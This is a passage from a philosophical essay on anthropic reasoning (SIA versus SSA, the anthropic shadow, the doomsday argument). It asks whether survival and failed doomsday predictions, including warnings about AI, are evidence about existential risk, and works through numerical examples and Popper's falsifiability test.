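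To apply SIA, suppose there are a million planets, and each one that survives the danger then has a thousand observers. The safe hypothesis implies 900 million observers who find that their planet has survived, and the dangerous hypothesis implies 100 million. SIA weights the hypotheses by these numbers, so the odds are again 9 to 1. Counting observers who lived before the danger does not change the odds, because they increase a hypothesis's weight by the same factor as they reduce the chance that a random observer is one of those living after it.

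SSA does not give extra weight to the hypothesis with more observers. If observers appear only after the danger, a random draw from them always picks someone whose planet survived, whether there are 900 million of them or 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the credence stays at 0.50.

Suppose that each of the million planets also had a thousand observers before the danger. On the safe hypothesis, 47% of all observers live after the danger (900 million of 1,900 million). On the dangerous hypothesis, 9% do (100 million of 1,100 million). Finding ourselves among the later observers therefore favours the safe hypothesis by about 5.2 to 1, which gives it a credence of 0.84.

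With one planet, a thousand observers live before the danger, and another thousand live after it only if the planet survives. On the safe hypothesis, the chance of survival is 0.9, and a random draw then has a half chance of picking one of the later observers, which gives 0.45. On the dangerous hypothesis, the chance of survival is 0.1, so the same calculation gives 0.05. The ratio is 9, as in ordinary updating.

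The last row covers one planet where observers can appear only after the danger. If the planet perished, that possible world would have no observers. Someone who counts such empty worlds among the possibilities will find her own existence nine times as probable on the safe hypothesis, and so give that hypothesis a probability of 0.90. To arrive at 0.50, she has to exclude the empty worlds and still treat the hypotheses as equally credible. This is the third step of the anthropic argument, that finding a clean past is equally probable whatever the true rate of catastrophe.

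### Why 0.84 and not 0.90

The shortfall in the result of 0.84 comes entirely from the doomsday argument, and survival keeps its full ordinary weight as evidence of safety. Under SSA, people who live before the danger should already be pessimistic, because being early is less surprising if few people come later. Early observers make up 53% of the total on the safe hypothesis but 91% on the dangerous one, so their credence in "safe" is about 0.37. Surviving the danger multiplies their odds by exactly nine, from 11:19 to 99:19, which gives a credence of 0.84.

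Trammell, an economist, found a similar pattern in an example with one planet that lasts at most two periods. The risk of extinction after the first period is either 50% or zero. In the first period, the risky hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 under SIA and 3/5 under SSA. In the second period, it has a probability of 1/3 under both. People who use SSA change their minds more because survival is ordinary evidence against the risk and also removes their reason for thinking that later people would probably never exist.

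SIA and SSA still give different answers when later people might or might not live. Trammell also compares a yearly risk of 1/2 with one of 1/10. If the world can last no more than two years, anyone who reaches the second should give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or 0.36, under both rules. If a third year is possible, SIA still gives 0.36 but SSA gives 0.40. Under either rule, surviving the first year lowers the probability of the higher risk.

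### What it takes to reach 0.50

Survival is uninformative in only two rows of the table. Both require SSA or something like it, and a danger that came before every observer in the reference class. They also require either a world large enough to contain survivors whichever hypothesis is true, or a decision to take one's existence as given.

The deadlier the danger, the larger the world has to be. In the example, with observers only after the danger and empty worlds counted as possible, ten planets give a credence of 0.61, and fifty bring it down to 0.50. If vacuum decay struck the average region every 10,000 years, the number of regions would have to be about 600,000 digits long before one was likely to have lasted 13.7 billion years. An infinite universe would be large enough, but a very large finite one might not be.

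The argument for 0.50 also requires all the planets to be equally dangerous. Suppose half are safe, half are dangerous, and we do not know which kind ours is. Ninety per cent of the survivors will then be on safe planets, so even under SSA, with many planets and observers only after the danger, our credence that our planet is safe should be 0.90. Trammell makes this distinction about supervolcanoes, writing that Earth's long record would be a poor reason to think that other planets are hospitable but is growing evidence that this one is. The argument therefore applies much better to a law of nature that is the same everywhere, such as the rate of vacuum decay, than to a feature of the Earth's crust.

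The answer also depends on how many members of the reference class would exist whatever happened. If one observer lived before the danger for every ten on a planet that survives it, the credence in "safe" is 0.64. Observers on other planets who never faced the danger have the same effect as early ones. If there are ten of them for each observer on a planet that survives, the credence is 0.89. The credence is close to 0.50 only if almost everyone in the class exists because their planet survived the danger.

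### Dangers that people create

Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases cannot threaten anyone until people have made them, so observers always exist before the danger does. Someone alive in 1940 could have estimated how likely humanity was to survive the next century. If we start from her estimate, survival is evidence in the ordinary way. In the example with many planets, survival multiplies the odds of "safe" by nine, however many people live later. With one planet, it multiplies them by at least nine.

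This does not guarantee a comforting result for someone who uses SSA and expects survivors to have a vast future. If a planet that survives goes on to have thousands of times as many people as lived before, early observers should give "safe" a credence of about 0.10, entirely because of the doomsday argument. Survival then raises that credence to about 0.50, whereas the same final figure in the third row of the table was not reached by a rise from 0.10. Someone who rejects the doomsday argument has no reason to stop at 0.50.

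A defender of the anthropic argument can restore the original result by narrowing the reference class to people who live after the danger. Everyone in that class has survived, so they learn nothing from having survived. But an ordinary person can live both before and after the danger, and it would be odd for her to discard what she has learned. *Anthropically Blind* illustrates this problem with a coin example.

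A player tosses a coin with sides marked zero and one, and she dies if it lands on one. She thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss she states the probability of a one, and her friend Timmy receives a prize that depends on how accurate she was, even if the toss kills her. After seven zeros in a row, the odds that the coin is fair are 1 to 128, so the probability of a one on the next toss is 1 in 258. If she learned nothing from surviving, she would still say 25%.

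Before the game, she can work out that 1 in 258 is the better answer for Timmy. On a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1,000 points, planning to say 25% after seven zeros would lose him an average of about 30 points on that toss alone, counting the games in which she has already died as zero.

In his post, Christopher King admits that planning ahead is a less conclusive test for dangers that came before the person reasoning about them. He could not have made a plan for the Cold War, because he was not yet born. He replies that it would be very unnatural to suppose that the danger changed when he was born. The view that only people born before a danger can learn from it has a further problem. Suppose that a nuclear war in 1962 would have killed everybody. On this view, a woman born in 1940 and her grandson born in 2000 could read the same history of the Cuban missile crisis, agree on every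 detail, and still have to disagree about how dangerous it had been.

Whether some natural hazards came before all observers depends on who counts as an observer. People were already alive when Toba erupted 74,000 years ago, so the eruption came before all observers only if the reference class excludes them, for example by including only people who can date volcanic ash. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's definition of "observerhood" corresponds to this narrower class, because it requires a species to be able to study its own record.

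### The cost of depending on a reference class

Crisford objects to this dependence in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He argues that the shadow appears only if the class of observers is limited to those at the same point in their planet's history. For real planets, he asks whether that point should be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language. With a wider class, the calculation gives the ordinary estimate plus a doomsday argument, as in the 0.84 row.

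In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom holds that an anthropic conclusion is scientifically respectable only if it stays much the same, within limits, when one changes the reference class. The doomsday argument fails this standard because it needs a very inclusive class, and a reasonable person could choose a narrower one. Crisford uses the same standard to argue against the anthropic shadow, which needs a very exclusive class. He thinks the shadow is, if anything, in a worse position than the doomsday argument, because its class is harder to define.

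Trammell reached the required rule another way, by asking what would leave someone's opinion completely unchanged by survival. Under this rule, you first pick a moment in history at random, then pick a world from those with somebody alive at that moment, keeping the hypotheses as credible as they were at the start. He thought nobody endorsed such a rule. In a later comment he accepted that one could describe it as SSA with a reference class tied to time, though not a class that anyone seemed to have argued for.

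*Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a defence of the doomsday argument, denies that having several reference classes is a problem. Its author was born at a latitude of about 56° north and can count himself in many groups. In each group, the number of people born further south gives a reasonable estimate of the number born further north, and so of the group's total. These estimates vary because the groups differ in size.

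That reply may work when the question is how many members a group has, but it does not help with the example above, where the question is whether a danger is severe. The severity does not depend on which group we put ourselves in. Yet for a danger with equal numbers of observers before and after, counting all of them gives a credence of 0.84, and counting only the later ones gives 0.50. At most one of these can be right, and SSA does not determine which.

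### Other costs of each assumption

SSA has stranger consequences than the doomsday argument. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) explores cases in which SSA seems to imply psychic powers and backward causation. In one, Adam and Eve are the only people alive. They know that the chance of Eve becoming pregnant is one half, and that if she does, two billion people will live in all. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the probability that each of them would be among the first two people is one if Eve does not conceive and one in a billion if she does. The couple can therefore be almost sure that she will not conceive, even though they know that the physical chance is one half.

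The best-known objection to SIA is also Bostrom's. In his thought experiment, physicists have two theories left that fit the evidence equally well, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because on SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable. Most people think she should wait for the result.

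*The Noonday Argument* points out that the doomsday argument has the same fault in the opposite direction, since it too makes people extremely sure about far-off things that nobody has observed. The presumptuous philosopher is therefore a poor reason to move from SIA to SSA. It is also a poor reason to accept the anthropic argument about survival, because SIA is not the only route to 0.90 in the example. Ordinary updating gives the same answer, as does SSA with one planet and observers before and after the danger, so rejecting SIA does not by itself support 0.50.

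*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) recommends a method that needs neither rule. You work out how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that somebody exists with all of your information except facts about which observer you are. As long as exact duplicates are rare, this probability is close to proportional to the number of planets that survive, because each inhabited planet is another chance for such a person to exist. That gives about 0.90 here without any reference class. In an infinite universe, though, someone with exactly your memories might be certain to exist under both hypotheses, and the method would then fail to distinguish them.

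Taking one's existence as given also avoids the need for a reference class, but Crisford's version of Russian roulette shows a problem with this approach. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger, survives, and must play a second round with whichever gun he chooses. If his survival is no evidence about which gun he holds, he has no reason to keep it. But a player who plans to keep the first gun has about an even chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, because he is certain to use the dangerous gun once. Crisford suggests a planetary version in which people know that one of two planets suffers far more catastrophes and must choose where to live. Someone who dismissed her own planet's quiet history as a selection effect might move to the more dangerous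 one.

He also notes an awkward result for cosmology. The usual explanation for why the Earth suits life so well is that there are a great many planets, and life arose on one that happened to suit it. If our existence could never be surprising, the Earth's suitability would need no explanation and would give us no reason to believe in the other planets.

### Matching credence to known chances

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, avoids choosing between SSA and SIA by starting with the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that one should usually set one's credence in an event equal to its known chance. People already use this principle for coins and dice. Anyone who knows that a coin is fair, and has no information about how it landed, should be 50% confident that it landed heads.

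The difficulty is deciding when an observer should match his credence to a known chance. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads and 10 people exist, or lands tails and 100 do. Jacob is one of them in either case. If he sets his credence in heads at 1/2 before he knows who he is, learning that he is Jacob favours heads by 10 to 1, and he ends up 91% confident that the coin landed heads without having seen it. If he sets it at 1/2 after he knows that he is Jacob, his credence in heads before he knew must have been 1/11. He cannot have a credence of 1/2 at both times unless the coin makes no difference to how many people there are.

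Thomas chooses the second option, as he did with Jill. People nearly always know who they are when they reason about chances, and the principle is most convincing in such normal situations. He thinks it would be unfortunate if nobody could say how likely a coin was to land heads without first working out how the toss might affect population size. Adam, who knows that he is Adam, can then assign pregnancy its known chance of one half. The doomsday argument also loses its force, because a person who knows her place in history can assign the possible lengths of the future their ordinary chances.

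In the example of the safe and dangerous hypotheses, this principle gives 0.90 whatever the number of planets. Jill, who knows who she is, should give the Earth's survival a probability of 0.9 on the safe hypothesis and 0.1 on the dangerous one. When she learns that it survived, she updates in the ordinary way. If Jack has the same relevant evidence, as Thomas argues, he should reach the same answer. Neither has to specify a reference class.

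SIA can also be used to defend these results. In the fair coin case, it makes Jacob favour tails by 10 to 1 before he knows his name, which he needs to reach 1/2 afterwards. Thomas thinks adding SIA is unnecessary. His own principle applies to events with known chances, so it does not by itself require anyone to side with the presumptuous philosopher, because the rival theories in that case are not outcomes of a chance process.

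It does, however, imply that a person who knew the coin was fair, but had no idea who she was, would have to be 91% confident that it had landed tails. Many philosophers would find that hard to accept. Thomas considers it bizarre to be totally ignorant of who, where and when one is, and he is content to "let the chips fall where they may" in that case.

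## The argument as a reply to failed predictions of doom

In ordinary disputes, people usually use the anthropic argument to answer a sceptic who has pointed out that predictions of doom keep failing. They rarely mention a reference class. Whether the answer works depends on what was predicted and what the sceptic infers from the failures.

### The sceptic's induction

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, imagines a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in a century or two but perhaps in twenty years. The man says that people will have heaven on earth if they have prepared, but will all die or suffer something worse if they have not. Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on making AI safe have the same form. Humanity has heard many such claims, and all have been wrong so far, so he gives them a weight very close to zero. Agreement among experts inside the movement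 would not change his mind much, because trusting the equivalent experts in the past would have misled him. He accepts that other people may have specific evidence about AI that they find more persuasive than the record of failed predictions.

Briggs's conclusion depends on which claims he counts. One commenter offered three counterexamples: a physicist in 1942 who warns that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province, and an Aztec scout in 1519 who reports strangers in giant boats. All three would have sounded far-fetched, but the weapons, the pandemic and the conquest all came. Briggs replied that he meant only claims that a godlike being will soon arrive and bring either paradise or ruin. The commenter doubted that history contains many independent claims of that kind, since Christianity accounts for so many of them. That would weaken the induction,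 because if a hundred preachers work out a date from the same scripture, their failures are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

Palladium's essay of April 2026 lists secular predictions instead, seven of them before AI. The latest of the seven, global warming, is still under way. If we nevertheless count all seven as failures, the calculation used earlier for years without nuclear war gives an upper limit of 35% on the share of such predictions that come true. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 9 chance of coming true, which is far too high to ignore if the prediction concerns human extinction.

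Ben Landau-Taylor's essay also makes an argument that does not depend on counting. He observes that popular fear of technology began later than rapid technological change. In the 1860s, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. The fear spread abruptly after the First World War had damaged people's belief in progress. Since then, he says, the same sequence has repeated. Intellectuals describe an extreme that is possible in principle, some of them vividly depict it happening within a decade or two, and journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original case.

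If Landau-Taylor is right, a popular prophecy is weak evidence of danger because people would have produced it whether or not the danger was real. This inference does not rely on our having survived, so the anthropic reply does not answer it. It is open to other objections, however. Landau-Taylor himself says that people after 1918 reasoned correctly when they expected weapons to become more destructive, so their fear was at least partly a response to evidence.

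### The reply, and a simulation of it

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, answered Briggs with the anthropic argument soon after his own post appeared on 5 May 2022. It suggests that people should therefore do more research on the risks and perhaps settle other planets. It also mentions the gloomier possibility that the far future will be emptier than we think and that we would do better to help people alive today.

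In the comments, Toby Crisford raised his example of the coin and the blue tile, in which the colour of the tile should not change anyone's estimate of the coin. The blog's author replied with an example in which an assassin kills everyone who is about to get more heads than average. He argued that a survivor who knew about the assassin would know that her estimate was too low.

He is right about the assassin, but extinction works differently. Suppose the coin lands heads either 30% or 50% of the time, and a player gets four heads in ten tosses, which is about equally likely with either coin. The average is three heads with the first coin and five with the second. The assassin would have killed her if she had the first coin, because four heads is above its average. If she is alive, she must have the second coin, so she should raise her estimate. She can infer this only because the assassin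 acts on the coin's true average. If he instead killed everyone who got more than five heads, he would spare her with either coin, and she would learn nothing from being alive. A volcano is like this second assassin, since it kills people by erupting, whether or not it has erupted more often than geologists would expect.

The LessWrong post arguing against the refrain "We've been fine before" has a more elaborate illustration, a simulation of 100,000 worlds. Each world begins with ten people, and its population doubles every year at first, then levels off at a randomly chosen limit of up to ten million. Fifty kinds of disaster, which kill 2% of the population, 4%, and so on up to 100%, each have a 1% chance of striking in any year. The post then compares the true frequencies of these disasters with those found by the average observer across all the worlds, who knows every disaster in her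 own world's past.

In the first version, the average observer finds disasters about as often as they really happen, except for those that kill everybody. A world that loses most of its people soon grows back, so it has about as many observers as a luckier one. In the second version, disasters that kill at least 82% of the population also lower a world's growth rate and the number of people it can support, though other events can raise both again. The average observer then finds the worst survivable disasters only about half as often as they really happen. The author does not offer this as a measurement and says the results depend heavily on the settings.

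The simulation does not show that an observer should double her estimate. Suppose a disaster has either a 10% or a 20% chance of striking each world, and halves the population of any world it strikes. The table counts the observers in 1,000 worlds that would each have 1,000 people without the disaster.

| | If the true chance is 10% | If the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Observers who find the disaster in their past | 50,000 | 100,000 |
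| Observers who do not | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| Share who find it | 5.3% | 11.1% |

In both columns, observers find the disaster about half as often as it happens. But someone who finds it in her own world's past, and does not know the true chance, has to compare the columns. Twice as many observers are in her position if the chance is 20%, so the evidence favours 20% by 2 to 1. The ratio would be the same if the disaster had harmed nobody, because the loss of population halves both numbers. A person who uses the self-sampling assumption, with all these observers in her reference class, would compare the shares in the bottom row and get a ratio of 2.1, which is only a small correction. The simulation could not have shown any of this, because it gives every world the same true rates.

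### Predictions that would have left witnesses

Most of the failed predictions on the sceptic's list were not about terminal catastrophes. The next table sorts several of Palladium's examples by who would have survived had they come true.

| Prediction | Who would have been left | Can selection explain the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Air war wipes out European civilisation | Survivors in Europe, and most people elsewhere | No |
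| Overpopulation brings mass starvation in the 1970s | Billions of people | No |
| Industry runs out of metals and fuel | Nearly everyone, but poorer | No |
| Rising seas flood coastal cities by 2015 | Nearly everyone | No |
| Nuclear winter causes worldwide famine | Survivors in most versions, nobody in the worst | Only in the worst version |
| "Cobalt bombs" irradiate the whole Earth | Nobody | In principle, but nobody built the bombs |

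The prediction about air war is especially informative because the war happened and people could measure how much damage air power did. That is much better evidence than a quiet period would have been. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Bombers did destroy much of London, Dresden and Tokyo. But Palladium estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused probably less than a tenth of all the deaths. Within about a decade, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before the war.

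The events in religious predictions would often leave witnesses too. The man in Briggs's example expects heaven on earth or possibly hell on earth, and either would have inhabitants. Palladium notes that Christian movements of this kind expected Christ to create a permanent utopia. The Social Science Research Council describes a typical prophecy as including a time of tribulation that usually only the worthy survive. If such prophecies came true, someone would remain to notice, so selection effects give little support to the suggestion that preachers may be good at predicting.

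*We live in the luckiest timeline* extends the reply to governments, arguing that we can't really tell how well they handle disasters on an existential scale, since we were bound to have survived the Cuban missile crisis and COVID. That argument may hold for a virus that would have killed everyone. But COVID killed millions of people, and the billions who survived can compare what different governments did. Those comparisons are evidence, though not conclusive, of how governments would handle a worse disease.

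### Smaller disasters and near misses

Even when a prediction concerns a terminal catastrophe, smaller disasters of the same kind can show how likely it is. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion argued that selection can hide a danger only if it kills everyone or no one, or nearly so. The commenter expected that if nuclear war had a serious chance of destroying humanity, the world would also have seen limited nuclear wars, with millions dead, every couple of years.

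The strength of this argument depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The table shows how many smaller nuclear wars, with at least a million deaths, we should then expect in eighty years.

| A war with ten times as many deaths is | Smaller wars expected in 80 years | Chance of having seen none |
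|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | about 6,400 | practically zero |
| 3.2 times rarer | about 71 | practically zero |
| 1.26 times rarer | about 1.2 | 31% |

Under either of the first two patterns, the absence of small nuclear wars rules out a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and selection does not weaken this evidence because small wars leave witnesses. Under the third, large wars are nearly as common as small ones, so the absence of small wars is little evidence about the risk of extinction. There have been too few nuclear wars to show which pattern is closest, and a limited war might nearly always escalate or hardly ever do so. The method does not work for vacuum decay, which has no smaller version to count.

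Near misses are another source of evidence. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* thought the anthropic shadow a weak argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and arguably nuclear weapons, because scientists know of few, if any, near misses for total extinction. The commenter tried to defend a narrower claim, that failed apocalypses are not strong evidence about *new* kinds of danger, because creatures like us in a much more dangerous environment would have found much the same past. On rereading this argument, the commenter worried that it was "too clever". Its conclusion is reasonable even without the anthropic premise, because an old record is poor evidence about a new danger that works differently.

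The simulation's creator draws the opposite lesson from near misses. He suspects that the real selection effect is much stronger than in his model, partly because nobody has found alien civilisations and partly because humanity has had so many apparent close calls. The nuclear close calls support him less than he thinks. If each of the 42 incidents mentioned earlier had a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war, the probability of getting through all of them without one was 1.2%. Even with selection, a random observer across many such worlds would have only a 4% chance of finding no war in her past, assuming that a nuclear war kills 70% of people (his own figure), that the first war ends the close calls, and that the population never recovers.

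If each incident instead had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war, the probability of a clean record would be 66%, or 86% for the random observer. So the record strongly favours the lower figure, whether or not we account for selection. Most of the incidents were probably less dangerous than they sound, or the safeguards worked better than people feared. This is only mildly reassuring, because even at 1 in 100 per incident, 42 incidents in eighty years amount to a risk of about 0.5% a year.

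A prediction can also fail because people acted on it. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post that collects answers to people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", accepts that past failed predictions are evidence against new ones, but only weak evidence. One of its answers is survivorship bias, since a prediction of extinction can only come true once. Will Petillo contributed another, which does not involve selection. He finds that most warnings supported by many relevant experts described real dangers. People averted the destruction of the ozone layer by cooperating after an early warning, and he gives similar accounts of nuclear war and, more tentatively, climate change.

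Petillo wrote his list from memory and admits that it is subjective. Still, a warning about what will happen *unless people act* has not failed if they then act. His version of the argument needs evidence that the danger was real, which scientists can get by studying ozone chemistry without waiting for the ozone layer to disappear. It also needs evidence that these dangers threatened human existence, as he claims, because a thinner ozone layer could do great harm without killing everyone.

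### Whether the reply would protect any prophecy

An obvious objection to the anthropic reply is that anyone who predicts the end of the world can use it, so it gives no reason to believe one prediction over another. If survival never counts against such predictions, a preacher who forecast a flood, another who forecast a fire, and a third who names a new date every year can all dismiss their failures, just as a careful scientist can.

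A consistent defender can accept this. Someone who thinks that the likelihood ratio is 1 should find every prophecy as credible after its date has passed as before. The preacher who picked his date from a dream had no support beforehand, so he has none afterwards. Astronomers who warn of an asteroid impact base their case on measurements, and can explain how the asteroid would strike the Earth and how much energy the impact would release. The defender must therefore judge each claim by its proposed mechanism. *Memetic Judo #1* likewise calls the sceptic's induction a rule for people who don't know any better and urges an examination of the concrete evidence. Palladium, from the other side, tells readers to insist on an argument that covers every step from the technology to the catastrophe.

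Even if the anthropic reply is sound, it can't defend a prediction that nobody anywhere would survive. Cold Button Issues remarked in the comments that people who expect God to end the world usually seem to mean that *all* possible worlds will end. If so, anyone alive after the date refutes the prophecy, just as our existence would refute a theory on which intelligent life arises nowhere. The reply applies only to predictions that allowed for some survivors, if only on other planets or in other possible histories. A preacher who said that doom was certain to come last year was wrong, and his defenders could use the reply only by changing "certain" to "very likely".

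### Judging the danger and judging the forecaster

A failed prediction can be evidence about both a danger and the person who predicted it. Selection effects mainly affect what it shows about the danger. To judge the forecaster, a critic can set aside terminal catastrophes and check the forecaster's record on predictions whose outcomes everyone could see.

Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s, for example, failed publicly, and according to Palladium he later became one of the chief organisers of the campaign to publicise nuclear winter. The failed forecast is some evidence about how much weight to give his opinion on nuclear winter, but not about how soot behaves in the upper atmosphere.

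Such evidence can be strong. Suppose a forecaster's method is either good, with eight in ten of its predictions coming true, or poor, with one in ten, and we initially think the two equally likely. Three independent predictions then visibly fail. This is about 91 times as probable if the method is poor, so we should be about 99% sure that it is. If the forecaster now warns of a terminal catastrophe, we should give the warning little weight, but we shouldn't treat it as evidence that the catastrophe won't happen. Someone who already gave the catastrophe a 5% chance, for reasons unrelated to this forecaster, should keep that estimate.

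A critic should also check how confident the forecaster was. Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it reasonable, on first hearing of certain possible threats to human survival, to assign around a 10% chance that they would lead to existential disaster by default. If each of Palladium's seven dangers had deserved that figure, the probability that none of them would come true is 48%. The record is therefore consistent with forecasts of 10% each, but it seriously discredits an activist who said that each disaster was certain. Garfinkel also observes that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Forecasters' methods have also been tested least on those risks.

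Many forecasters cannot be scored in this way because they never gave a number. Palladium finds that the most careful writers describe only possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong when a scenario does not occur. Their followers turn the scenarios into predictions with firm dates, and critics blame the original writers when the dates pass. Landau-Taylor thinks the blame is partly fair, since the writers are generally happy to lend their authority to the popular version.

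## In what sense the argument makes risk claims unfalsifiable

Some critics point out that predictions of doom have failed, and also complain that nothing could ever count against them. If survival is no evidence of safety, someone who predicts extinction by a certain date can live past that date and see no reason to change her mind. Critics often call such a prediction "unfalsifiable", a term from the philosopher Karl Popper.

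### Popper's test

In 1919 Popper's friends in Vienna admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. Popper (1957) recalls in *Science*, a lecture about his own work, that he once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case immediately, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this case Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Adler had interpreted all the earlier cases using the same theory, so they showed only that he could make a case fit it.

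Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so that stars near the Sun in the sky should appear slightly further from it than they really are. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory, but Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition found one. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the prediction could have failed.

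Popper also noticed that people can always rescue a failed theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory. He called this a "conventionalist stratagem" and thought it lowered or destroyed the theory's scientific status. His example was Marx's followers, who made testable predictions about the coming revolution, then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence when the predictions failed. Soothsayers instead make predictions too vague to fail. Popper's remedy was to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory. In a passage quoted in *Popper vs Conventionalism* (Forrester, 2017), he adds that scientists should retest a theory rescued by a stratagem and be ready to reject it.

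Popper thought that untestable ideas could have value. He expected much of what Freud and Adler said to prove important, and he believed that nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths. A claim about extinction could therefore be unfalsifiable and still be true.

### Three complaints under one name

People who call a forecast of extinction unfalsifiable may have any of three complaints in mind:

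- The forecast is only a probability, and a single outcome cannot refute a probability.
- Nobody would be left to confirm the forecast if it came true.
- The forecaster refuses to count survival as evidence against it.

No single outcome can strictly refute a claim about probability, but this is true throughout statistics. A dry day does not refute a forecast of a 90% chance of rain. Popper addressed this difficulty in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) by arguing that scientists can agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis forbade them. A long run of dry days, each with a forecast 90% chance of rain, would then count against the forecasts.

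The complaint that nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction gets Popper's test backwards, since he required only that a theory could be refuted. A single person alive in 2101 would refute the prediction that humanity will be extinct by the end of 2100. The optimist's prediction that humanity will survive does worse on this test, because nobody on Earth could ever record that it had failed. The complaint does have some force against a prediction without a date, because no amount of survival contradicts the claim that humanity will die out one day. People who forecast extinction also can never build up a record of successes.

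Only the refusal to count survival as evidence is special to the anthropic argument. Ordinarily, if someone gave extinction a 90% chance by 2100, survival to 2101 would count heavily against her forecast. The anthropic reply is that it can't, because survival is the only outcome anyone on Earth could observe. If she gives this reply only after the date has passed, it looks like one of the stratagems Popper objected to. She is consistent if she gave it in advance, but then no one could have used her forecast to predict what they would observe.

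### What a survivor should conclude

This refusal conflicts with a simple rule of probability. Your present credence in a hypothesis should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you expect, on average, to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today.

Suppose Anna thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. On one, humanity has a 90% chance of dying out by a given date, and on the other it has a 1% chance.

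| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the 90% hypothesis | 10% | 90% |
| Probability on the 1% hypothesis | 99% | 1% |
| Anna's overall probability | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Credence in the 90% hypothesis, given this outcome | 9.2% | 98.9% |

The two figures in the bottom row, weighted by the row above, average 50%, which was Anna's initial credence in the 90% hypothesis. So if she survives, her credence should fall to about 9%.

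If she plans to stay at 50% after surviving, the average rises to about 72%, because extinction would raise her credence and survival would not lower it. She could bring the average back to 50% by planning to stay at 50% after extinction too, but then extinction would not count as evidence that the danger had been high.

Survival does not refute the 90% hypothesis or show that Anna is safe. If the same risk applied to another period of the same length, she should put the chance of extinction in that period at about 9%, which is far below the 45.5% she started with but still alarming.

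How well survival can test a forecast depends on how high a risk the forecaster claims. In the next table, the starting odds are again even between the forecaster's claim and a risk of 1% per period.

| Risk claimed for each period | Credence in the claim after one safe period | Safe periods needed to bring it below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 2 |
| 50% | 34% | 5 |
| 10% | 48% | 31 |
| 2% | 49.7% | about 290 |

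The anthropic reply therefore matters a lot to someone who claimed a 90% chance of catastrophe, but hardly at all to someone who claimed 10% for a single deadline. Even without it, surviving the deadline is only weak evidence against the 10% forecast, which already gave survival a 90% chance.

### If nobody is left to hold an opinion

A defender of the anthropic argument can answer that the rule averages only over credences that someone will hold. Extinction leaves nobody to hold one, so the defender would delete the right-hand column of Anna's table. The only later credence is then the survivor's, and if that is 50%, the average is also 50%.

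But the 98.9% in that column is Anna's present credence in the 90% hypothesis, conditional on humanity dying out. The laws of probability connect it to her other present credences whether or not anybody is alive later. Jill, Thomas's observer on Mars, would also be alive to hold an opinion after either outcome. If she starts with Anna's views, her credence in the 90% hypothesis will be 9% when she sees that the Earth's people have survived.

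The defender's answer also gives odd results in cases where nobody dies. Suppose a hospital gives a patient one of two sedatives, chosen at random. The strong one keeps 90% of patients asleep past noon, and the mild one keeps 1%. The patient is awake at noon. If she had been asleep, she would have had no opinion then, but she should still be about 91% sure that she was given the mild one.

The defender may say that this case is different because the sleepers will wake up later and form opinions then. But suppose they never wake. The patient who is awake at noon still has the same evidence about her sedative, so it is hard to see why she should go back to 50%.

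The defender has a stronger case with people who, like Jack, first think about a danger after it has passed and so have no earlier credence to revise. Philosophers still dispute that case. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that we could not observe a lifeless world, but holds that this "does not automatically dissolve the question" of what life's existence supports. Its argument depends on rejecting the view that we should simply take life as given. A forecaster who names a future date cannot use this defence, because she and her critics are alive before the date and can say in advance what they will conclude if they survive.

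### What the reply leaves open

Even if the anthropic reply were sound, it would only remove an objection, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves every prior unchanged. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) sets a similar limit in cosmology, finding anthropic principles justified only when they explain a bias in what we observe or expose a flaw in an inference.

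The reply would also take away some of the optimist's evidence. If we were bound to observe survival, an optimist who treats each safe year as further proof of safety makes the same mistake as Adler, who counted each new case as support for his theory although he would have interpreted any case that way.

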